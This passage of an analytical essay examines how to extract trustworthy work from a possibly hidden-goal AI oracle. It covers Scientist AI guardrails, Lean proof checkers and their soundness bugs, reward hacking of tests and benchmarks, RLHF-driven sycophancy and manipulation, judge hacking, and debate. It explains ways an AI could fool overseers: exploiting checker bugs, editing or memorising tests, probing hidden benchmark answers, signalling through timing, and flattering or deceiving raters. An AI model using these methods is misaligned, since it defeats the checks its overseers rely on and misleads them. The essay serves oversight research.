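The proof is only a few lines long once *C* is assumed to be limited, so the argument depends on the estimates of *R* and *C*. The figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ is a poor guide to *R* because errors in a neural network are rarely independent. A network that learned one rule, such as "understate the harm this chatbot does", could make all 10,000 errors at once. The chance of that is the chance of learning the rule, which might be small but is far greater than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and his co-authors say that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. They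 also reply that a hidden planner inside the network would still have to produce the same rare pattern of errors, so *R* and *C* already cover it. That is true by definition, but it doesn't show how large *R* and *C* are.

*C* is even harder to estimate. A network may predict people and companies better if it contains machinery for planning, and training would then favour networks with that machinery. Nobody knows how often that machinery would steer the network's own answers.

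Researchers could test a claim that *R* is small by looking for dangerous networks among those of similar accuracy. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would be only weak evidence for it, because random networks are almost never accurate and researchers can't sample enough good ones. A weaker result doesn't depend on the estimate of *C*. With unlimited computing power the Predictor approaches the posterior, so the system is safe in the limit if the posterior would be safe behind the same guardrail. This result doesn't apply to any Predictor trained in practice, because training always stops before that limit.

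### What the argument leaves out

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and not as an absolute guarantee. It covers only hidden goals in the Predictor itself. Bengio and his co-authors exclude:

- honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power
- misuse by people who get honest answers and do harm with them
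- hazards that the training data don't reveal, because the theorem measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm and not by the true risk
- agents that somebody builds on top of the Predictor
- training data that somebody has selected to steer the result
- several Predictors that interact with each other.

The designers also have to assume that small risks don't add up to a large one. Suppose the guardrail lets each answer raise the odds of a disaster by up to 5 per cent. A hundred answers could then multiply the odds by about 130, even though each one passed the guardrail. A limit on the total risk would prevent this, but the designers would need to know how the risks of separate answers combine.

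The guardrail also treats withholding an answer as the safe choice. That is usually right when somebody asks about toxins, but if the guardrail withholds an accurate warning about a bank, the regulator may miss its chance to prevent a collapse. Bengio and his co-authors say such cases need a separate analysis.

### What exists so far

Much of the design is a list of properties that a working system would need:

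| Part | What Bengio and colleagues specify | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting text | Two kinds of record, with doubtful text treated as claims | An algorithm that does the sorting |
| Training objective | Only the Bayesian posterior gets a perfect score | A tested objective that brings a large network close to it |
| Consequence-invariant training | A ban on rewarding effects, and the symmetry between futures | Proof that a practical training method has the symmetry |
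| Guardrail | A limit for each answer | A rule for combining risks over many answers |

Fornasiere and his co-authors add that nobody yet knows how to make sure the Predictor correctly predicts what would follow from each answer it might give. The counter example and the whole treatment of self-fulfilling forecasts depend on those predictions.

The 2026 paper reports no experiments, but Bengio described two kinds to 80,000 Hours. LawZero would train small models from scratch, with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It would also continue training a large existing model with the new objective, then measure whether the model deceives people less without becoming less capable.

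The second comparison already has a known problem. LawZero found that most models with freely available weights do worse on standard tests after a little further training on any data. Bengio suspects that the models' developers had fitted them too closely to the tests. If so, a lower score after LawZero's training wouldn't show that the training had made a model less capable.

LawZero had roughly 40 staff in July 2026 (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*). Later that month, it announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and testing parts of the system (LawZero, 2026). In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027.

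### Predicting agents without becoming one

A good Predictor must model liars, companies and other AI systems, and some people doubt that it could do so without becoming an agent itself. Bengio and his co-authors answer that a Predictor can model a liar without lying. If the evidence suggested that a hidden agent was at work, an honest Predictor would estimate a higher risk of harm, and the guardrail would withhold more answers.

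This reply assumes that the Predictor's answers match what it has worked out internally. Ensuring that they do is known as eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) claimed a partial solution. He argued that with enough data and computing power, people could trust the Predictor whenever it was highly confident, though it might not reveal some of what it had worked out. That would be enough for a guardrail, which can withhold an answer when the Predictor is uncertain.

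When an audience member asked which part might be hardest, Bengio named the meaning of the hidden statements. He couldn't completely rule out that it would drift. For instance, "X is true" might come to mean "well-informed people would say X", and the two agree about almost everything people have written. Bengio and his co-authors expect a distorted meaning to clash with measurements, proofs and the rest of the data. That is persuasive for chemistry, where many measurements exist, but much less so for "this method keeps a superhuman AI honest", where nobody has measurements and well-informed people may be wrong. Bengio suggested testing for drift by comparing the Predictor's use of language with that of an ordinary language model. The drift in this example could pass that test, since ordinary models learn from what people say.

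A short critique, *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, raises the old objection that a tool may recommend building an agent, for instance when someone asks how to cure cancer. The guardrail is meant to catch such advice, and would if the Predictor predicted the danger.

Bengio himself intends to build an agent from the Predictor. The agent would use the Predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal without causing harm, then choose accordingly. A separately trained agent might learn to find actions whose harm the guardrail underestimates, so he wants one network to serve as both agent and guardrail, with training that keeps the agent away from actions where the guardrail is unsure. The 2026 theorem doesn't cover this system, and a search through many actions would turn up the guardrail's rare mistakes.

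### Whether it could keep up

According to the same critique, a system can't learn what causes what unless it acts. Data might show that people who take a drug recover more often, but that could be because healthier people take it. Passive observation does have this problem, but the training data would also include experiments that people have run. The system could learn from these as a student learns from a published drug trial, without having given anyone the drug.

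The objection that a system which chooses its own experiments will learn faster is harder to answer. Bengio replied that the Predictor could estimate how informative each experiment would be, and that people or a guarded agent could then run the best one. That recovers some of the advantage, but each round takes longer if people run the experiments, and the guarded agent doesn't exist yet.

Bengio doesn't expect training a Predictor to cost much more than usual, because it can use the same networks and hardware. A company that wanted an equally capable Predictor to monitor its existing model would need roughly twice the computing power, since it would have to train both. He also thinks that a Predictor might be more capable than an ordinary model, because it has to reason about causes, which change less than surface patterns. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked why the companies weren't investing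 in it if that was true. Bengio said they were preoccupied with competing and had not yet seen the mathematics. The mathematics has since come out, but it doesn't show which kind of model is more capable.

Time may be the bigger problem. The safety argument requires LawZero to train the Predictor from scratch, which would cost billions of dollars at full scale. Bengio therefore wants to start with a guardrail that companies can attach to the agents they already have. LawZero could make one sooner by retraining an existing language model. He thinks that would probably be good enough, but accepts that it would lose the mathematical guarantee. The existing model would already have learned to imitate people, and perhaps to please them. The guardrail might still be a useful monitor if its errors differ from those of the agent it watches, and LawZero can test directly whether they do.

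### When the predicted author is a misaligned AI

Even a perfect predictor with no goals can produce dangerous text. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) considers how people might get alignment research from a model that only predicts. For example, they could give the model the title page of a brilliant paper dated 2040 and let it predict the rest. But by 2040, a misaligned AI might be writing most of the brilliant papers. The model would then accurately predict what that AI would write, including any flaw meant to deceive the reader.

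Asking for better work can make this worse. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that misaligned AI systems dominate research by 2040, and that a paper this good is 20 times as likely to appear if they do. Once the model takes the paper's quality into account, the chance that it comes from a world they dominate is

0.1 × 20 / (0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1) = 69 per cent.

Hubinger and his co-authors suggest asking for work that people could plausibly have written, choosing an earlier date, or describing a world in which powerful AI is unlikely to exist. But work that people could have written is less likely to contain anything they couldn't have found themselves, and a predictor may treat an unlikely description as false.

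Honest training doesn't remove this danger, because an honest prediction can reproduce what a dishonest author would write. Scientist AI avoids the danger only if people ask the right kind of question. Bengio and his co-authors argue that anyone could in principle recover ordinary next-word predictions from the Predictor's probabilities, and so could use it to write the paper from 2040. Fornasiere and his co-authors would let users ask only about facts, not about what an agent would do or say.

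Under those rules, the AI company would have to describe a particular method and ask the Predictor how likely that method is to keep a stronger model honest. The company's researchers could write the description themselves or let the Explainer propose one. Where the data contain little evidence about such methods, an honest probability from the Predictor might be close to what the researchers would have guessed.

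## Checking answers that a program can verify

A program can check the proof that the mathematician gets from the AI system, whatever the system's goals are. The AI company has no such check for an answer about an alignment method, so it can't tell whether a confident answer comes from sound reasoning or from a hidden agenda.

### Why the author of a proof doesn't matter

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People could do the check by hand, but it has so many steps that they generally use software called a proof assistant. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013.

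People write Lean proofs as source code, which can include small programs that search for parts of the proof. Lean expands this code into a fully explicit proof, and a component called the kernel accepts it only if every step follows from Lean's fixed rules. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in their MIT lecture notes *Lean*, consider this a natural fit for AI, because a small trusted kernel can check proofs from an untrusted source. People need to trust only that the kernel works and that the statement being proved means what they think it means.

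Until recently, formal proofs took too much work to be much use. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017), Sarma and Hay had already suggested mathematical software as a practical place to study oracles. They compared theorem provers with computer algebra systems, which calculate answers but don't prove them. Such a system might give the integral of *x*ⁿ as *x*ⁿ⁺¹/(*n* + 1). This is right except when *n* = −1, where the formula divides by zero and the correct answer is the logarithm of *x*. Most users never notice such faults. Sarma and Hay worried that a more general AI using the software could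 exploit these faults to give people wrong answers that were hard to verify. They proposed proof checkers for systems that combine algebra with theorem proving, so that nobody would have to trust the algebra.

### Seventeen million lines that nobody had read

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers.

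Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a prose version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge decided not to publish it. He instead released 17 million lines of uncommented Lean code, and wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. That is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Nobody could explain the proof from end to end, but the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They applied four criteria from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post published eight days before the proof.

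The formal statement has to express the intended claim. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ is not equal to *c*ⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean will still compile it, because its rules allow false statements to be written down.

The Riemann hypothesis was easy in this respect because Mathlib, the Lean community's shared library, already contained a definition of it that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. In that definition, the hypothesis is that if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is ½.

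Other statements are much harder to check. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions.

The code also has to compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors. This takes a powerful computer and some caution, since compiling a Lean project can run programs that its author put there. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox and soon ran out of memory. He could compile it only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Dozens of people reported compiling the Riemann proof successfully, and they all obtained the same exported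 file, which contains the explicit proof as plain data, with no programs to run.

The third criterion is that the code proves the intended statement and not a different one with the same name. An author could redefine a term deep inside the 17 million lines, or add the conclusion as an axiom. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file that contained the statement and imported only Mathlib. Two tools compared the statement in this file with the theorem in Alpöge's code, and the two matched. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) also reports that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, and that its 8,322 Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

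Finally, the proof itself has to be valid. Sutherland's page gave these results on the evening of the release:

| Checker | What it is | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel, file by file | The official checker | Accepted all 175,187 files |
| nanoda | An independent checker in the programming language Rust | Accepted the full export in 27 minutes 42 seconds, on 80 threads |
| con-leche | A checker with a proof of its own correctness | Accepted all 1,468,418 declarations in 3 minutes 15 seconds, on 64 threads |
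| lean4lean | A checker that closely follows the official one | Accepted all 175,187 files, five of them only after Sutherland raised a time limit |
| Lean's kernel, on the full export | The official checker, on a single thread | Still running |

Older versions of con-leche and of a related checker called con-ron neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because they didn't support one of its data types. The newer version of con-leche could check it.

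The communities' statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, but Maier reports that this run was still unfinished a day later. This discrepancy matters little, because the same kernel had already accepted every file separately and several other checkers had accepted the export.

The mathematician Michael Rubinstein repeated the main checks at the University of Waterloo. On 25 November, a group at Anthropic posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. All six checkers that Rubinstein ran on the shorter proof accepted it (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). He is also writing an explanation for human readers. Its second draft has 265 pages and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other hypotheses that it doesn't prove. People have therefore been able to rely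 on the theorem well before understanding why it is true.

### When the checker is wrong

A single fault in a checker can let it accept a proof of anything. Suppose it accepts that 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by any number *x* gives 0 = *x*, so all numbers are equal. Logicians use the term "soundness bug" for a fault that lets a contradiction through. In 2026, as AI got better at finding software faults, people found several soundness bugs in Lean.

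The best-known case involved the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" he had produced with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's kernel had failed to check part of one kind of definition. The proof contained an invalid expression in the unchecked part.

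Nanoda did check that part, but an unrelated bug made a week-old version accept the proof too. Whoever or whatever built the proof had chosen an invalid expression that this version would miss. Nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug, and Lean's developers fixed theirs within an hour of receiving the report. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official kernel because its author had carried over that part of the kernel's design.

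De Moura concluded that independent checkers still work if people keep them up to date, since the false proof needed two different bugs. The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson was less impressed, and wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that the main one had missed. He compared the practice to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it breaks down too. Two days later, de Moura reported that a security-focused AI at OpenAI had found several more faults in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This only partly answers Paulson, because these faults came from a deliberate search and not from false theorems that somebody had submitted as genuine.

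Other bugs were outside the kernel's logic or needed special access. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes one that a malicious program could exploit only by running in the same process as the kernel. Ilunga (2026), in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, used a fault in how Lean handles text to make it show a nonsensical proof as correct. The fault was present in Lean 4.33.1, the version Alpöge used, but it could not have affected nanoda's check, because nanoda is a separate Rust program and read only the exported file.

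These bugs matter more for an oracle than for an honest mathematician, because the oracle may have a reason to look for them. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 whenever the checker accepts its proof. If it has a 1 per cent chance of finding a real proof and a 5 per cent chance of finding a usable bug, it does better by looking for the bug. Now suppose the proof must also pass a second checker, in which the oracle has an independent 5 per cent chance of finding a usable bug. Its chance of cheating successfully falls to 0.25 per cent, so it does better by trying to prove the theorem. A fault that both checkers share, like the one in Lean's kernel and lean4lean, would remove this benefit.

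The Lean developer Joachim Breitner calls the worry theoretical so far, writing in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody explicitly asked it to. That is reassuring about current agents, but a successful attempt would look like an ordinary proof until somebody found the bug. People can at least keep an exported proof and check it again with better programs years later, which they can't do with a conversation that persuaded a gatekeeper.

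### Proving the checker correct

Breitner thought the real solution was a checker proven never to accept a false theorem. His first attempt justified every step in a second logical system as it ran, but was too slow. He then supervised Claude as it wrote a checker called con-leche and proved it correct in advance.

De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that this proof shows everything con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. So if set theory contains no contradiction, con-leche can't accept one. The proof also rules out programming mistakes in the checker's code. It doesn't make the checker slow, since con-leche executes about 30 per cent fewer instructions than the official kernel when checking the whole of Mathlib.

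Con-leche could still go wrong if there were a fault in the compiler that turns its code into a running program, or in the supporting software it runs on. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and a verification tool to prove that the translation follows the same method. The result, con-ron, depends on a different compiler, and a bug in Lean's compiler is very unlikely to exist in Rust's as well.

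This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is correct, and that proof could depend on an undiscovered bug in the kernel. But developers can examine one fixed proof at leisure, before any oracle submits anything, and recheck it whenever they find a bug.

I am more concerned about how much of this work one family of models did. Claude found the Riemann proof with Alpöge and wrote con-leche. Sutherland and Rubinstein ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. There is no sign that anything went wrong, and others can repeat the checks from published files. But if the aim is to protect against a hostile Claude, a checker that Claude wrote and a report that Claude helped to produce aren't fully independent evidence. Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote, is more valuable for this purpose, even though nobody has proved it correct.

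### The property that people wrote down

A checker can confirm only the requirements people give it. Suppose a company asks an oracle for a program that sorts lists, with a proof that the output is always in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The company can rule out that program by also requiring the output to contain exactly the same items as the input. A program that meets both requirements might still take a century to finish, or send a copy of every list to somebody else.

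The largest recent example is a project by Anthropic and the company Theorem. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Proofs of this kind had previously taken experts years.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 small test programs, about two per library, each of which runs its library in a specific way. Engineers normally use these programs for fuzzing, which means feeding software huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it breaks. Claude proved that, for inputs under 64 megabytes, the programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

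That excludes many of the faults that attackers exploit, but it doesn't show that the libraries give the right answers. A decompression library could return the wrong file every time without crashing. The proofs also don't cover functions that the test programs never call, or larger inputs. They are about a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, so people using other chips need a further argument that the result applies to those chips.

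Verification is also limited by faults in the surrounding software. Kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The verified code behaved as proved, but fuzzing found a memory fault in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proof had assumed was correct. It also found a way to make the program stop responding, which nobody had written a requirement to prevent.

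The code often needs translating before anyone can prove things about it. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) converted cryptographic software into Lean and had AI systems find the proofs. Lean's kernel checked every proof, so the AI systems couldn't get an invalid one accepted. But the result applies to the original software only if the conversion was faithful, so the conversion tool needs as much scrutiny as the kernel.

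Readers can make a similar mistake with mathematics if an AI supplies both a formal proof and an explanation in English. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) points out that an AI can produce a valid Lean proof that doesn't follow the written argument, and argues that this happened with OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow. The theorem in Lean is still proved, but anyone who wants to reuse the written argument has no guarantee that it is right.

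Sometimes the formal proof that comes with a paper isn't of the paper's main result. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Xena counted 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked Lean code could easily have assumed so.

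### Tests that a system can learn to pass

Most software has no formal proof, and engineers check it by running tests. Sarma and Hay noted that tests are simple and remarkably effective, while formal verification gives a much stronger guarantee but may be harder than writing the program. However, a test covers only the inputs somebody tried. A program that takes one 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests per second would take 585 years.

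Random tests are good at finding accidental faults but almost useless against deliberate ones. If a program goes wrong on one input in 10,000, then 50,000 random tests will miss the fault less than 1 per cent of the time. If an oracle writes a program that misbehaves on a single secret number, the same number of tests has about three chances in a quadrillion of finding it. A proof covering every input would rule out such a fault, provided that the misbehaviour breaks the property people wrote down.

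A system can also score well without writing a working program. If it has the tests, it can store the expected answers and look them up, as some models in the MONA experiments did. If it can change the testing software, it can make that software report a pass. Both are forms of reward hacking, which doesn't require a long-term plan or a hidden goal.

Hiding the tests helps, but every published score reveals something about them. Suppose a benchmark has 100 hidden yes-or-no questions and reports only the total. A system can answer "yes" to all of them, then change one answer at a time and see whether the total rises or falls. After 101 attempts it knows every answer and can get a perfect score without understanding any of the questions. Reinforcement learning on a fixed benchmark may involve far more attempts than that, so people need fresh questions for the final evaluation.

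Tests are still worth running on an oracle's programs, and for many tasks no stronger check exists. But passing a test is evidence that a program is correct only to the extent that the system had no easier way to pass than writing a correct program. Benchmarks for alignment methods have the same problem.

### Running a theorem through the box

The mathematician should settle as much as possible before the oracle sees the question:

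1. She writes the statement in Lean, using definitions that experts have already checked where she can, and saves it where the oracle can't change it. A colleague then tries to break it with extreme values. Trying zero would have exposed the false version of Fermat's Last Theorem.
2. The oracle writes its proof. A sealed machine compiles the code and produces an export, and only this file goes to the checking machine.
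3. At least two up-to-date checkers, with as little code in common as possible, examine the export. Neither should come from the oracle or a closely related model. A simple script that people have read runs them, compares the theorem with the saved statement and lists the axioms.
4. The oracle gets its reward only if every check succeeds. It gets nothing for an easier theorem, a nearly complete proof or a persuasive explanation.
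5. She receives the verdict, and the laboratory keeps the export for later checks.

The session has to stay open until the checks finish, which might take minutes or many hours. Rubinstein's run of all six checkers took five hours, even on the short version of the Riemann proof.

If one checker accepts a proof and another rejects it, the oracle should get no reward, and the staff should look for a bug before asking it anything else. Rewarding such a proof would train the oracle to find more bugs. If a checker can't read the file, as happened with older copies of con-leche, it has neither accepted nor rejected the proof. The staff can update the checker and try again, but they should not drop it just because the others have accepted the proof.

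The laboratory could also occasionally ask for a proof of a statement that its staff know to be false. If the checkers accept a proof, the laboratory learns that the checkers have a bug and that the oracle is willing to exploit it. A clever system may recognise the trap, so a clean record on these questions is only weak evidence of good behaviour.

Rewarding only finished proofs gives the oracle very little to learn from when a theorem is hard. The mathematician can break the theorem into smaller ones and reward each separately, but she should choose them herself, because an oracle rewarded for every theorem it thinks of and proves can collect unlimited reward from trivial ones such as 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + 2 = 3.

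The AI company can use the same procedure wherever it can say exactly what it wants. It might ask for a proof that the program guarding the oracle's answer channel releases only answers on the approved list. The proof would also have to show that every answer leaves at a fixed time, so that the oracle can't signal through its timing.

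## Judging answers that no program can check

Most of what the AI company wants from its oracle is prose, such as a proposal, an argument that the proposal will work, or an interpretation of some experiments. Lean can't check any of that, so somebody has to read it and decide whether it is good. If that decision sets the oracle's reward, training will favour whatever makes readers approve.

Companies already train language models this way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to score well with the reward model. This can encourage flattery without anyone asking for it, because an answer can win a comparison either by being right or by agreeing with what the rater already believed, and the reward model cannot distinguish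 the two.

### The best of a thousand answers

Suppose a reader's approval of an answer is the sum of two unrelated scores, one for truth and one for persuasiveness. Each score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A system writes 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest approval.

Approval then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner beats the average answer by 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.58 points. Truth and persuasiveness vary equally, so each supplies half of this lead. In general, truth's share of the lead is

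(spread of truth)² / [(spread of truth)² + (spread of persuasiveness)²].

If persuasiveness varies three times as much as truth, truth supplies only 1/(1 + 9), or a tenth.

| Spread of persuasiveness | Winner's lead in approval | Part due to truth | Part due to persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.24 | 3.24 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 3 | 10.25 | 1.02 | 9.23 |

The winner in the bottom row is about as true as the best of four answers would be if they were judged on truth alone. It is still truer than the average answer because truth and persuasiveness are unrelated in this example. If the most persuasive answers tend to be less accurate, selecting by approval can produce a winner that is worse than the average answer.

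Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, did this kind of selection on purpose. They used 56,283 conversations about British politics to train a reward model that predicted how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, an AI system wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. With openly available models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points on a 100-point scale and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. With commercial models, persuasion rose by only 0.63 points, possibly because their candidate replies differed less from each other. The inaccuracy seems to have been a side effect. Persuasive replies contained more factual claims, and models that made more claims tended to get more of them wrong, but telling one model to invent facts did not make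 it more persuasive.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result. Let *g* be 1 if an answer has some fault and 0 if it doesn't, and let *U* be the fraction of answers that score no higher than it. Picking the best of *N* answers changes the frequency of the fault by

*N* × Cov(*g*, *U*ᴺ⁻¹).

When *N* is large, *U*ᴺ⁻¹ is close to zero for all but the top-scoring answers. The fault therefore becomes more or less common depending on whether it is over- or under-represented among those answers.

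To find out which happens in practice, they took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and had reward models score 64 replies to each that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The replies endorsing the mistake scored higher on average for about 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring reply from a larger set led to more sycophantic replies, while on the others it led to less sycophantic ones. Training on approval can therefore do a lot of good on most questions and still teach the model to reinforce people's mistakes on the rest.

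### What approval has taught so far

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in all five AI assistants tested, across four kinds of writing task. In existing comparison data, answers that matched the user's views were more likely to be preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

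A year later, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied harder tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, giving people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answer was right. After RLHF, the models were no better at reading comprehension or programming, but they were better at convincing people that their answers were right. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 per cent for reading comprehension and 18.3 per cent for programming. An engineer with a week would probably catch more of the errors, but the questions people ask an oracle would also be harder.

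Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs up. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify those users and behaved properly with everyone else. Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens in real products, but it shows that a model can have a good average record and still manipulate some users.

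On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it three days later. In a passage quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, OpenAI explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it promised to change its training techniques and the standing instructions it gives the model. OpenAI could act quickly because the fault was obvious to ordinary users, but a flawed step in a technical argument would not cause the same outcry.

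Users' ratings are also a poor way to correct the problem. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50 per cent more than people did, even when users described deceiving someone. In two experiments, the 1,604 participants rated the sycophantic answers higher in quality and put more trust in the model that gave them.

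*From Preference Data to Personalization*, by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), has since questioned how much of this comes from a general human preference for agreement. The researchers point out that agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy. They graded how far the answers in three large sets of human comparisons agreed with the user. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

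| Who compared the answers | All claims | Mistaken moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, as if they had written the request | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Users of a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall preference is weak, and for two of the three groups it almost disappears or reverses when the user is wrong. The preference seems to depend heavily on who does the rating and what instructions they follow.

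A company could replace its raters with an AI judge, but that brings similar problems. Bhattacharjee and his co-authors trained a small model with AI judges whose instructions stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained with instructions that played these values down. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes mathematics training in which an AI judge set the reward. Between steps 101 and 150 of one run, the judge accepted 97 per cent of the wrong answers that broke off before the end, and nearly every complete wrong answer. The models were making ordinary mistakes, such as slips in arithmetic, and had not discovered a clever trick.

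### Two systems and a judge

A reader who can't find the flaw in an answer may still recognise it when somebody points it out. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei built on this idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018). One AI system defends an answer, an equally capable one attacks it, and a person decides which one won. Only the winner gets a reward, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

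*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that submits a large change to a company's software. Its opponent says that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The first system traces the calculation step by step, and the opponent objects only to the step that calls a standard library. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the company runs a different version. The judge now has to look up a version number, without having to understand the whole change.

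In the mathematical version of debate, Irving and his co-authors proved that a judge with modest computing power can settle any question in PSPACE, the large class that interactive proofs also cover. Unlike an interactive proof, a debate can draw on human judgement for its smallest questions. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a circuit with *s* logic gates can compute the answer, the judge needs to inspect at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits of the debate, or about 23 bits for a million gates.

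The 2018 proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Without it, a dishonest debater can hide a flaw where neither side can find it. Suppose it claims that an enormous number is prime, when the number is actually the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the claim is false. The dishonest debater splits the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor. To win, its opponent has to pick a range that contains one, but nobody knows an efficient way to find it. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it has also come up in experiments with human debaters.

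Prover-estimator debate changes what the opponent has to do:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. The prover splits the claim into a few smaller ones, and the estimator gives probabilities for those.
3. The prover picks one of the smaller claims and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. They split that claim in the same way, and carry on for a fixed number of rounds.
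5. A person judges the last, smallest claim. The prover gains if it was right about the direction of the estimator's error, and it gains more the larger the error was.

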